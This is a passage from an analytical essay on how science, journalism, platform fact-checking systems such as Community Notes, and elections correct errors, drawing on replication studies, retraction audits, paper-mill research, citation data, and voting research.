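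The SCORE results are mixed evidence about self-correction. Hundreds of scientists looked for errors in their own disciplines and published what they found, which few governments or companies have done on such a scale. But a defence agency funded the work, not the journals that had published the papers, and the results came between seven and seventeen years after the originals. Many researchers may also have had doubts all along, since the people SCORE asked to forecast the replications were right more than three quarters of the time. If specialists can often recognise a weak finding, the problem is less in noticing errors than in the later steps of the correction loop.

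### Corrections and retractions

A journal that learns of an error can print a correction, attach an "expression of concern" or retract the paper. Journals don't do any of these very often. *Correction notices in psychology* puts the rate at about one correction per 100 articles. It also cites a check of 35 articles with open data in the journal *Cognition*. Of these, 24 contained at least one number that outsiders could not reproduce, and 13 still did after the original authors helped. Many of the errors were probably trivial, but the error rate must be far higher than the 1% correction rate.

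A recent audit, *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025), followed errors through most of the correction process. The researchers had been looking for promising treatments for the brain injury that follows a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. They found hundreds of compounds that apparently worked in animals, although doctors have no effective treatment for patients. They doubted these results, so they dropped their original question and searched the papers for duplicated images, first by eye in a random sample of 80 and then with software in all 608. In many papers, all or part of the same picture appeared as the result of different experiments.

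Aquarius and colleagues judged 243 of the papers they checked (40%) to have real problems. No reviewer, editor or reader had previously pointed out the problem in 231 of those (95%), though some of the papers were fifteen years old. A duplicated image may be an honest mistake and does not prove that the treatment failed, but Aquarius and colleagues think the pattern is too widespread for every case to be innocent.

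They reported what they found to the journals and on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 papers, retracted 19 and put a warning on 12. They had taken no action on roughly two thirds. Some editors had had little time, since the auditors were still reporting new problems that month, but the first reports were two years old. In nine of the 55 corrected papers, the correction left problems in place or the auditors found new ones. Only 12 of the 86 actions had nothing to do with the audit, so without one group of outsiders who happened to become suspicious, journals would have acted on about 5% of the problematic papers.

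The 40% comes from one fast-growing field in which fraud may be unusually easy, so it should not be applied to medicine as a whole. More generally, a low retraction rate can mean either that a field makes few serious errors or that nobody is looking for them.

### What happens to citations

Even a correct and public refutation does no good if researchers don't hear of it. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), von Hippel tried to measure whether they do, using 98 psychology articles from 2008 that one large project had attempted to replicate, with results published in 2015. Articles that failed to replicate lost only 5% to 9% of their citations compared with those that replicated, a drop von Hippel could not distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of articles citing an original study also cited the replication.

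Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found that papers were cited less after they failed to replicate. They modelled how citations to such papers normally rise and fall with age, then compared the predictions with the actual citations of 228 papers after the failure. On average, a paper received about 21 citations a year after failing to replicate, while the model predicted 24 if it had not failed. This decline of 14% grew over time.

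The two results are closer than they look. With only 98 papers, von Hippel's study could easily miss a modest effect, and failing to distinguish a drop from zero does not show that there was none. The methods also differ in ways that would push the estimates apart:

- Von Hippel compared failed replications with successful ones. If psychologists in those years were losing faith in older studies generally, citations to both groups would fall and the comparison would cancel this out. Clark and colleagues used each paper's own past as the standard, so some of their 14% may reflect a general change of mood.
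- All of von Hippel's replications came from a single project that reported about a hundred results together, where any one failure was easy to overlook. Clark and colleagues added many failures that had appeared in papers of their own.
- If the decline grows each year, the answer depends on when one stops counting.

Estimates of the share of citations that are critical after a failure run from 3% to 12%. If none were critical before the failure, Clark and colleagues' figures would imply that approving citations fell by between 16% and 24%. This correction is real but slow and partial, with more than three quarters of approving citations continuing.

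Hardwicke and colleagues read articles citing the original studies of four well-known effects, including ego depletion. Of the citations of the 1998 ego depletion paper, 79% were approving before the failed replication and 77% afterwards. For a study that claimed people feel more amused when they hold a pen in a way that makes them smile, the share fell from 88% to 78%. In sixty articles, researchers cited both an original study and its failed replication and still sided with the original. That can be reasonable, but only about half of these articles included a reason. According to *Pandora's Box*, studies in leading journals that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, both before and after the failure became known.

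*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments in which people's belief in a refuted finding fell sharply when the refutation appeared in the same journal as the original, and when the original authors accepted it. So an error that its authors refuse to admit also takes longer to disappear from other people's work.

### Paper mills

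Everything described so far could happen among honest researchers. In the early 1980s, after several scandals, *Science* and *Nature* published assurances that the same process would deal with fraud too. *The Shifting 'Self' of Science's Self-Governing Capacity* quotes a 1983 article in *Nature* saying that science would probably expose fraud "in the long run", though perhaps not all of it and certainly not soon. People at the time were mostly thinking of individual cheats.

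The problem now includes paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fake or worthless research and sell authorship. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues collected about 33,000 papers that specialists suspect of coming from them. The number of suspected papers doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and the scientific literature as a whole doubled every 15 years.

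If suspected papers double every 1.5 years, they would grow by a factor of 2^(6/1.5) = 16 over six years. Retractions, doubling every 3.3 years, would grow by 2^(6/3.3) ≈ 3.5, and all papers, doubling every 15 years, by 2^(6/15) ≈ 1.3. If journals at first retracted 30 papers for every 100 new suspected papers, six years later they would retract about 105 for every 1,600, or fewer than 7 per 100. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had so far retracted 29% of the suspected papers they could trace, and they expect the figure to end up near 25%.

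These trends are very uncertain. The collection contains only papers that somebody has already caught, so part of the growth may come from more people searching. Growth at this rate also cannot last long, or fakes would soon outnumber all other papers. But the collection is certainly incomplete. The team estimates that there may be 100 times as many paper-mill products as anyone has identified (New York Times, 2025).

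The study's most troubling findings concern the editors who were supposed to check the papers. *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could identify 45 who had handled retracted or publicly criticized papers far more often than chance would explain. These 45 made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and had handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30% of its retracted ones. More than half had also written papers that the journal retracted. A cluster of them sent most of their own submissions to one another. More peer review of this kind would not help, because author and reviewer were working together.

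The mills also adapt. Databases such as Scopus can drop journals with poor standards, and universities often give no credit for papers in journals Scopus has dropped. One Indian broker kept a public list of journals in which it guaranteed publication. A journal on the list that covered HIV care published an article about roasting hazelnuts. When Scopus dropped a group of the listed journals, the broker replaced them. The list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024.

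Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, explains the incentives with a game much like Olson's problem of collective action. Five players each have $10 that they can put into a pot, which then grows by half and is shared equally. If everyone pays in, each gains $5. If one player keeps his money, he gains $12 and the others gain $2 each. Punishment can keep players honest in such a game, but three out of four fake papers are never retracted, so punishment is too rare to deter many people.

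### More papers, some of them written by AI

AI adds to this load by making papers easier to write. The clearest figures come from arXiv, the largest repository of preprints, which are papers posted before any journal has reviewed them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took nearly eight years to double the first time and about two years the second. More submissions do not automatically bring more volunteers to screen them, and in September 2026 the volunteers and staff faced almost 9,000 support tickets.

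Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while the repository improves its tools. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Times Higher Education (2026) reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* that October brought a record 42,152 submissions. One month is too short to judge the policy. But even if the cap worked, it would not separate good papers from bad, and it would restrict a careful researcher with three sound results as much as a paper mill.

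Other measures are just as blunt. In May, Cole (2026) reported that arXiv would ban researchers for a year if they submitted "AI slop". SocArXiv, a social science repository, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

It is harder to establish how much of the new material AI has written. The HKUST Library cites a 2025 analysis in which up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of a language model's help, while a manual check of 200 papers found that only 1% disclosed it. Help with writing doesn't make a finding false, and it benefits researchers whose English is poor. The danger is that, as Singer (2025) observes in *Confronting the inevitable*, the cost of producing one more fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive.

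Overworked reviewers have good reason to use AI too, since it would reduce the work of reviewing. But a model that reviews a paper it helped to write may well miss the same mistakes again. AI is more useful as a checker when it looks for errors that the author's own tools would not have prevented, as the image software did in the brain-haemorrhage audit.

### The case for the defence

Scientists who defend their institutions can point out that much of this evidence is old. SCORE tested papers from 2009 to 2018, and many journals have since begun requiring authors to share data and code. Some also offer registered reports, in which the journal accepts a study before anyone knows the result. Sharing makes checking easier. When authors had shared both data and code, SCORE's researchers could approximately reproduce the results of 91% of papers, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the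 data from public sources.

It is less clear that sharing data makes findings more likely to be true. Rerunning an analysis on the same data can reveal mistakes and some manipulation, but a result that arose by chance will still reproduce. Economics did better than most fields in SCORE's tests of reproduction, yet only 42.5% of its papers replicated with new evidence, the lowest rate of the six disciplines. Only 24 economics papers were tested this way, so the low ranking may be due to chance. Tyner and colleagues also found no significant change in replication rates between 2009 and 2018. The stronger reforms came later, and testing whether they worked will require another project of the same kind.

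A cleverer defence is that science does not need to correct most of its errors. Nearly 40% of psychology articles get five citations or fewer in their first three years, and a false finding does little damage if nobody uses it. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* describes simulations in which researchers publish freely and replicate mainly the findings that attract interest, which saves them from checking thousands of papers that everyone will ignore.

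This seems right as advice on where to spend money, but as a defence of current practice it relies on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that researchers act on the replications, when the citation studies suggest that most of them carry on as before. The second is that an ignored paper stays ignored, when a systematic review gathers every study on a question, cited or not. Aquarius and colleagues were writing such a review and found the literature too contaminated to use.

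The best argument in defence of science is that it corrects errors faster in fields where checks take few resources, are independent and reward the people who do them. Genetics has some of these advantages, and one other discipline now has them to an extreme degree.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematician who wants a computer to check a proof writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Every definition has to be explicit, and every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the proof, or on whether anyone would be embarrassed if it were wrong.

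On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and at 17 million lines of Lean it was too long for any referee to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein confirmed the result, along with a shorter version of 76,000 lines that had appeared in the meantime (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

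The same method can also check old work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days, and that it exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, and the theorem stands, but human referees had missed them even in a field with strict standards of proof.

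AI has widened the gap between the effort of writing a paper and the effort of checking it, which is a problem for journals but matters much less for formal proofs. One machine can write a million lines and another can check them, so a flood of bad proofs wastes computing time without misleading anyone. People still have some work to do, though far less than reading the proof would take. They have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier claim that resembles it. They also have to trust the kernel, the program that checks each step, which is one reason to run several independent checks.

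Scientists in most fields cannot copy this, because their claims depend on what happened in the world as well as on reasoning. A computer could confirm that Baumeister's averages follow from his data, but not that 67 people sat in a room in the 1990s and behaved as the data describe, that their behaviour measured self-control, or that other people would do the same. In the example of the 80 published discoveries, all 45 false ones would pass a perfect arithmetic check. Only new evidence can expose them, and gathering it for ego depletion took 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 volunteers.

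Software can still do part of the work, such as rerunning the statistics or searching for duplicated images, and journals have little excuse for leaving this to volunteers. But the claims about AI that matter most to a regulator are largely empirical. A company may be able to prove that a piece of code meets its specification, but nobody can list in advance all the situations in which a model might give dangerous advice to a frightened patient. Evidence about whether it will do so will have the same weaknesses as evidence in psychology.

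## How the press, fact-checkers and crowd-written notes correct falsehoods

Few people read scientific journals. Most learn about AI, and about most other things, from news reports and social media, where a false claim can reach millions of people in a day. Newspapers do part of what Harari describes as the costly work of finding the truth. On social media, professional fact-checkers and volunteers who write short corrections now share that work.

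### How a newspaper corrects an error

A newspaper often learns of an error when somebody in the story complains. An editor at the same paper asks the reporter for notes or a recording, decides whether the complaint is right, and then amends the article, prints a correction or does nothing.

Editors have reasons to admit mistakes. Journalists at rival papers enjoy exposing them, and the European Journalism Observatory reports that American readers value corrections and see them as a way for a paper to regain credibility. Losing a libel case can also be expensive, and many American states reduce the damages if a publisher corrects a story promptly. But libel law protects only identifiable people and organisations, so it may not cover a false story about a vaccine's side effects.

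Checking published stories takes time that a small newsroom could spend on new ones, and a partisan audience may not want the correction. In 2023 Fox News paid the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million to settle a libel suit over claims that its machines had rigged the 2020 US presidential election. Messages disclosed in the case showed that some presenters did not believe the claims and that executives worried about losing viewers. The settlement did not require Fox to admit on air that it had spread falsehoods.

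Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, measured how often American newspapers correct their errors. According to Slate, his researchers clipped locally produced stories from ten metropolitan dailies, including the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Wichita Eagle. They sent questionnaires to the main sources in 3,600 articles. The Wilson Quarterly reports that about 70% replied and that they identified 2,615 factual errors. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that the papers corrected 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories he followed up, slightly under 2%.

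The sources had noticed these errors, but only about one in ten told the newspaper. The larger obstacle was getting the newspaper to admit the mistake. When 130 sources asked for a correction, the papers published four, or 3%. At that rate, about 97% of the errors would still have stood even if every source had complained.

Some of the refusals were probably justified, since sources can be wrong or call an unflattering story inaccurate. The figures are also nearly twenty years old. An editor can now fix an online article in a minute, though an unannounced fix doesn't reach people who have already read it. Printed corrections gave little information. The Wilson Quarterly cites Bugeja and Peterson of Iowa State University, who found that only 30% gave the time of the error and very few explained how it happened.

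### Professional fact-checking on platforms

Fact-checkers avoid this conflict of interest because they check other people's claims. From 2016 Facebook, now part of Meta, paid outside organisations to do this. A fact-checker picked a widely shared post, consulted records and experts, and published an article with a verdict. Facebook then labelled the post and showed it to fewer people. But the company decided what the fact-checkers could check, and it forbade them to flag false posts by politicians.

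Fact-checks change beliefs modestly. A 2020 review by Walter and colleagues, cited in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), pooled 30 studies of political beliefs and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who read a fact-check end up with a more accurate belief than the average person who did not, compared with 50% if fact-checks had no effect.

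Coverage is a harder problem, because professional fact-checkers can check only a small share of what people post. Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines make the unmarked ones look more accurate, which they call the implied truth effect. Professionals are also slow. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that during the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

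In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Professional checking continued in other countries, but in September 2026 Meta began testing notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company suggested its work with professionals could end. Meta's Oversight Board urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

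Outsiders can't easily tell how well Meta's notes work. The company says that 1.4 million contributors have produced over 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026) calculates in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is fewer than four notes for every hundred contributors. For the month before the 2026 midterms, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta had shown to users. A quarter were about politics, and some corrected politicians, whom Meta's old fact-checking programme had exempted. But many offered opinions or needless context instead of corrections.

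### How Community Notes chooses a note

Meta copied its system from Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. X publishes the code and the ratings, so researchers can study Community Notes in detail.

A new contributor can only rate other people's notes. *Community Notes* (2025) explains that contributors earn the right to write after their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict. A writer then attaches a short note to a misleading post, usually with a link to a source. At first only other contributors see the note, and they rate it Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). X's main model predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as:

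μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is a baseline for all ratings on the platform.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. Some people call nearly every note helpful.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line that represents viewpoint. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness once the other terms have accounted for what they can. X uses it as the note's score.

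Every hour, X's computers search for the values that best fit all the ratings, which places people who rate the same notes alike close together on the line. The model uses no data on who is on the left or the right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared people's positions on the line with separate estimates of their politics in 13 countries and found that the line matched the main political divide in each.

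Suppose, for example, that μ is 0.4, every rater has a leniency of 0, and f_u is +1 for right-leaning raters and −1 for left-leaning ones. If R and L are the average ratings from the right and the left, the best fit has R = 0.4 + i_n + f_n and L = 0.4 + i_n − f_n, so i_n = (R + L)/2 − 0.4 and f_n = (R − L)/2. X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Note | Average from the right (R) | Average from the left (L) | i_n | f_n | Result |
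|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right likes it | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Hidden |
| The left is divided | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Hidden |
| Both sides like it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Shown |

Now suppose that 90 right-leaning people and 10 left-leaning people rate the note that only the right likes. It has 90% support and would win any ordinary vote. But its score is still 0.10, because the formula uses the average within each group, not the group's size, so adding another thousand right-leaning raters would not help. The note needs support from the left, but an average of 0.6 there is enough if the whole right approves.

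Laprevotte lists these thresholds as current in November 2026, along with other tests, such as a minimum number of favourable ratings. The 0.40 threshold has not changed since *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the system.

The example leaves out a penalty in the real model that pulls scores towards zero. It works like adding about nine imaginary raters who give the note no credit. A note with ten real ratings keeps 53% of the score it would get without the penalty (10/19), and a note with 100 keeps 92%. The penalty stops a handful of friends from getting a note approved, but it also leaves some good notes undecided. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every test in the main model except the score, and about a third of them had ratings that were good enough but too few. Most such notes get no more ratings after three days.

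### How many notes appear, and how soon

X shows readers about one in ten proposed notes. Laprevotte puts the share at 9%, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found 12% for notes written up to March 2025. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, raters had voted down only 3% of the notes and never reached a verdict on the other 85%.

In early 2025, half of the successful notes appeared within about 15 hours of the original post. Laprevotte reports an average of 26 hours, probably longer because a few very late notes raise the average. Both figures are much shorter than four days, but most posts on X get most of their attention within hours.

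Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, measured how much the delay before a note appears limits its effect. They tracked 40,074 posts from the spring of 2023. For each post that received a note, they built a comparison from posts that had been spreading in the same way but whose proposed notes never appeared. After a note went up, people reposted the post 46% less than the comparison predicted, but over the post's whole life the reduction was only 11%. Together, these figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts expected without a note came before the note arrived (11.4/45.7 ≈ 0.25). The reduction in views over the post's whole life was smaller, at 6%.

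### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI systems that write notes, but only humans may rate the notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes shown each day has since risen by 86%. In June 2026, their own AI writer drafted 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed.

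An independent test suggests that AI-written notes are of good quality. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI's notes more favourably on average. But X showed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, while human notes received 51.

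X's incentives are less reassuring, because they reward AI writers for winning over raters. An AI writer can submit up to 50 notes a day if its success rate with raters is 10%, and up to 500 if the rate is 20%. Miller and colleagues trained their system on notes that raters had liked, and they use a filter to skip posts where a note is unlikely to succeed. The filter saves volunteers' time but directs the extra effort towards posts that people already agree are false. One company's models also now draft half of the corrections on its own platform, so a mistake those models tend to make could appear in thousands of notes.

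### When agreement and truth part

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count. The Associated Press's automated feed had added the other leading candidates' votes a minute before his, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Pratt had in fact received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. The county's records were public, and a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration called the claim false. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the rumour, but X showed none of them.

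Most of the accurate notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters were split. Under the formula in the example above, a note that one side unanimously rejects can't score more than 0.10, however good its evidence. The same rule also kept back eight notes that defended the rumour, which a simple majority vote might have shown if enough believers had voted.

The pattern extends well beyond one rumour. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of notes about the election succeeded, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. Notes about scams and impersonation succeeded 39% of the time, presumably because no political party backs scammers.

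A single line may also miss some disagreements. When Andreou and Sirivianos gave the model a second line, it seemed to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream media. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided the left from the right, X had shown 72% of those that were also neutral on trust, but only 12% of those that divided people most on it. Some of the hidden notes may have been worse, but a correction that cites a health agency may also stay hidden because some raters distrust the agency, whatever the evidence.

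People can also agree on something false, or on something that isn't a factual claim. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that raters are disproportionately likely to mark notes as helpful when the notes argue or express opinions. Outright errors seem to be rare, at least where good sources exist. Miller and colleagues cite a check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. Agreement across camps is therefore decent evidence that a note is true, but a lack of agreement is little evidence for or against the post itself.

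### Fact-checkers and notes on the five steps

Volunteers have an advantage in *noticing* falsehoods because they are so numerous, but they choose which posts to work on. By March 2025, X's users had requested notes on 1.91 million posts, and contributors had proposed one for only 12.5% of these. Employers can assign professional fact-checkers to claims that are dull but harmful. Both systems make *reporting* easy, since neither a fact-checker nor a note writer needs permission from the person who posted the falsehood.

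Fact-checks and crowd-written notes don't require the person who made the false claim to admit anything, which removes the obstacle that stopped most of the corrections in Maier's study. But they do require someone else's consent. On X, a correction needs support from some of the people whose side the falsehood favours. Simulations by Truong and colleagues, which Laprevotte cites, suggest that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the notes they target. Meta's old programme depended on the consent of the company, which could exempt politicians and later cancelled the programme in the United States.

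A label or note is only a partial *repair*, because the false post stays up unless its author deletes it. Chuai and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that a note roughly doubles the odds of deletion. *Spreading* the correction is the weakest step for both labels and notes, because people who have already seen a post are unlikely to return to look for a correction. DiResta reports that Elon Musk, who controls X, has said the platform will message people who engaged with a post that later received a note. That would help, but only with posts that get a note.

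### Whether crowds do better than credentialed checkers

Good experimental evidence supports using crowds to correct falsehoods. Slaughter and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which groups of as few as 15 ordinary people identified misinformation as accurately as professionals. Drolsbach and colleagues found that users trust notes more than plain misinformation flags, largely because a note explains what is wrong. Professional fact-checkers also tend to have similar training and sources, so they may be more likely to share the same errors than members of a politically mixed crowd. Anyone can also download X's data and rerun the decision to show a note, which isn't possible with an editor's judgement.

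The laboratory evidence proves less than it seems to. Those studies typically count the crowd as right when it agrees with the professionals, so they can show that crowds do about as well, but not better. The researchers also chose what participants judged, whereas X's volunteers choose for themselves and often pick posts by their political opponents. The volunteers' votes are not fully independent either. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that backing a note that ends up Not Helpful can count against a rater, which gives raters a reason to guess how others will vote.

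Defenders of professional fact-checking also point to the false posts that crowd-written notes miss. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* examined 894 posts on X that European fact-checkers had judged false or misleading around the 2024 European elections. Only 12% carried a note or another warning, and 69% showed no sign of any action. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Both comparisons favour the professionals because they leave out false posts that only the crowd caught, and Science Feedback is itself a fact-checking organisation. Even so, they show that most of the false posts the professionals identified had no correction attached.

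It is less clear how much crowd-written notes depend on professional work. DiResta says that notes usually cite professional fact-checkers, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found such links in only 3.5% of proposed notes. At least 26% did cite established news outlets. Volunteers rarely do original reporting, such as calling a county registrar or reading court files. They mostly link to people who have done it, often reporters at newspapers that seldom correct their own mistakes.

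## How elections, courts and constitutional amendment correct political errors

A reporter can prove that a minister lied but cannot remove the minister from office. That takes a vote or a court order, and getting rid of a bad law can take a constitutional amendment.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought political theory should start by assuming the kind of self-interested officials who, according to Harari's critics, make self-correction unreliable. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he criticised Plato for asking who should rule and answering that the wise should. *Who Should Decide?* (2010), a post on a blog about Popper's philosophy, explains his objection that wise and good governments are hard to find. He asked instead how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, and he valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government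 without bloodshed. In a later version of his question, which *Plato contra Popper on 'Who should rule?'* quotes, he also allowed for dishonest rulers.

Voting out a government requires less of people than finding the truth does. Suppose prices rise by 10% after a government imposes a tariff. Economists have to separate the tariff's effect from the effects of oil prices and a bad harvest, which may take years. Voters only have to decide that they would rather take a chance on someone else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces Popper's politics largely to his view of scientific method, in which a theory is kept only until a test refutes it.

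*Who Should Decide?* concludes that people who want parties to hold seats in proportion to their votes are still asking who should rule. Proportional systems can keep an unpopular party in power through coalition deals, but they can also remove one, as Poland's did in 2023.

### What voters have to notice

An election can correct an error only if voters notice a bad outcome, blame the people responsible for it and find an alternative on the ballot, and if incumbents who lose leave office.

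Voters easily miss a disaster that somebody prevented. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians who want votes therefore have a reason to favor relief over preparation.

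Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that voters were more interested in preparation than legislators assumed. The two findings are compatible, since people can favour flood defences in a survey but not know, when they vote, which party paid for them.

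### Sharks, droughts and blame

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels have argued since 2002 that voters often punish leaders for bad luck, a habit they call blind retrospection. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and resorts along the shore were three-quarters empty in high season. Achen and Bartels estimate that the attacks cost President Woodrow Wilson about 3 percentage points that November in the four counties that depended on beach tourism. They also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and concluded that voters usually punished the party in power for them.

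Elections give leaders weaker reasons to govern well if voters blame them for droughts and credit them for good harvests, because a competent president can then lose and a poor one can win.

*Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (Fowler and Hall, 2016) tested the claim that shark attacks reduce the vote for the president's party, using all 97 fatal attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack was associated with a loss of half a percentage point in that county, too little to distinguish from zero. Fowler and Hall then applied Achen and Bartels's method to nearly 600 state results from elections with no shark attacks. It produced an effect as large as New Jersey's in 32% of them and a statistically significant effect in 27%. A sound test would find a significant effect about 5% of the time, but coastal counties often swing differently from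 inland ones even without shark attacks.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never made a general claim about shark attacks. They wrote that the 1916 attacks mattered because local businesses lost a lot of money and people explicitly blamed Wilson. They accused Fowler and Hall of ignoring history, for example by counting Hudson County, with its docks and warehouses, as a beach county in one version of the analysis. They also pointed out that Fowler and Hall had not addressed the droughts. In their view, the 600 comparisons showed only that many things influence elections.

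In *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that this last reply misses the point. If coastal counties often swing on their own, a swing in 1916 is weak evidence that sharks caused it. Gelman thinks the data are consistent with either an effect or no effect, and that the burden of proof is on those making the surprising claim. He seems right about the sharks, but his argument doesn't weaken the evidence on drought, which matters more because droughts affect far more voters.

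Even if voters do punish leaders for events outside their control, this would not prove that voters are foolish. Ashworth and colleagues argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that such an event can still reveal something about the leader. Suppose half of all mayors are competent, and voters can learn about a mayor's competence only from how the town fares in a storm. A storm seriously damages 20% of towns with competent mayors and 60% of towns with incompetent ones. After serious damage, the chance that the mayor is competent falls from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25%. A challenger from the same pool still has a 50% chance of being competent, so voters are right to replace the mayor, even though they know he did not cause the storm.

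Fowler admits, in comments that Gelman quotes, that it is very hard to show either that voters are competent or that they are not. He suggests that the two sides agree on tests before collecting data. Until they do, the safest conclusion is that voters respond to bad results but are poor at sorting out the causes. If the results are bad enough, that is sufficient for Popper's purpose of removing bad governments, though voters sometimes remove good ones too.

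### How often democracies recover

An election cannot remove a ruler who has arranged not to lose. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, tracks this danger by asking more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries on hundreds of features of democracy. Its researchers use these terms:

- **Autocratization** means that a country becomes significantly less democratic.
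- **Breakdown** means that it stops being a democracy altogether, though it may still hold elections.
- A **U-turn** is a period of autocratization followed by a recovery linked to it, with no more than five years between the two.

In *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues counted 102 U-turns since 1900, or 52% of all episodes of autocratization. Over the last 30 years the share was 73%. The average U-turn lasted eight years, including both the decline and the recovery. Democracy returned to its earlier level in 70 cases and rose above it in 22.

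These figures include many countries that were never democracies, because a harsh dictatorship that goes back to being a milder one also counts as restored. In an earlier version with 98 U-turns, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) found that only 44 had begun in democracies, and democracy broke down in 39 of those before it returned.

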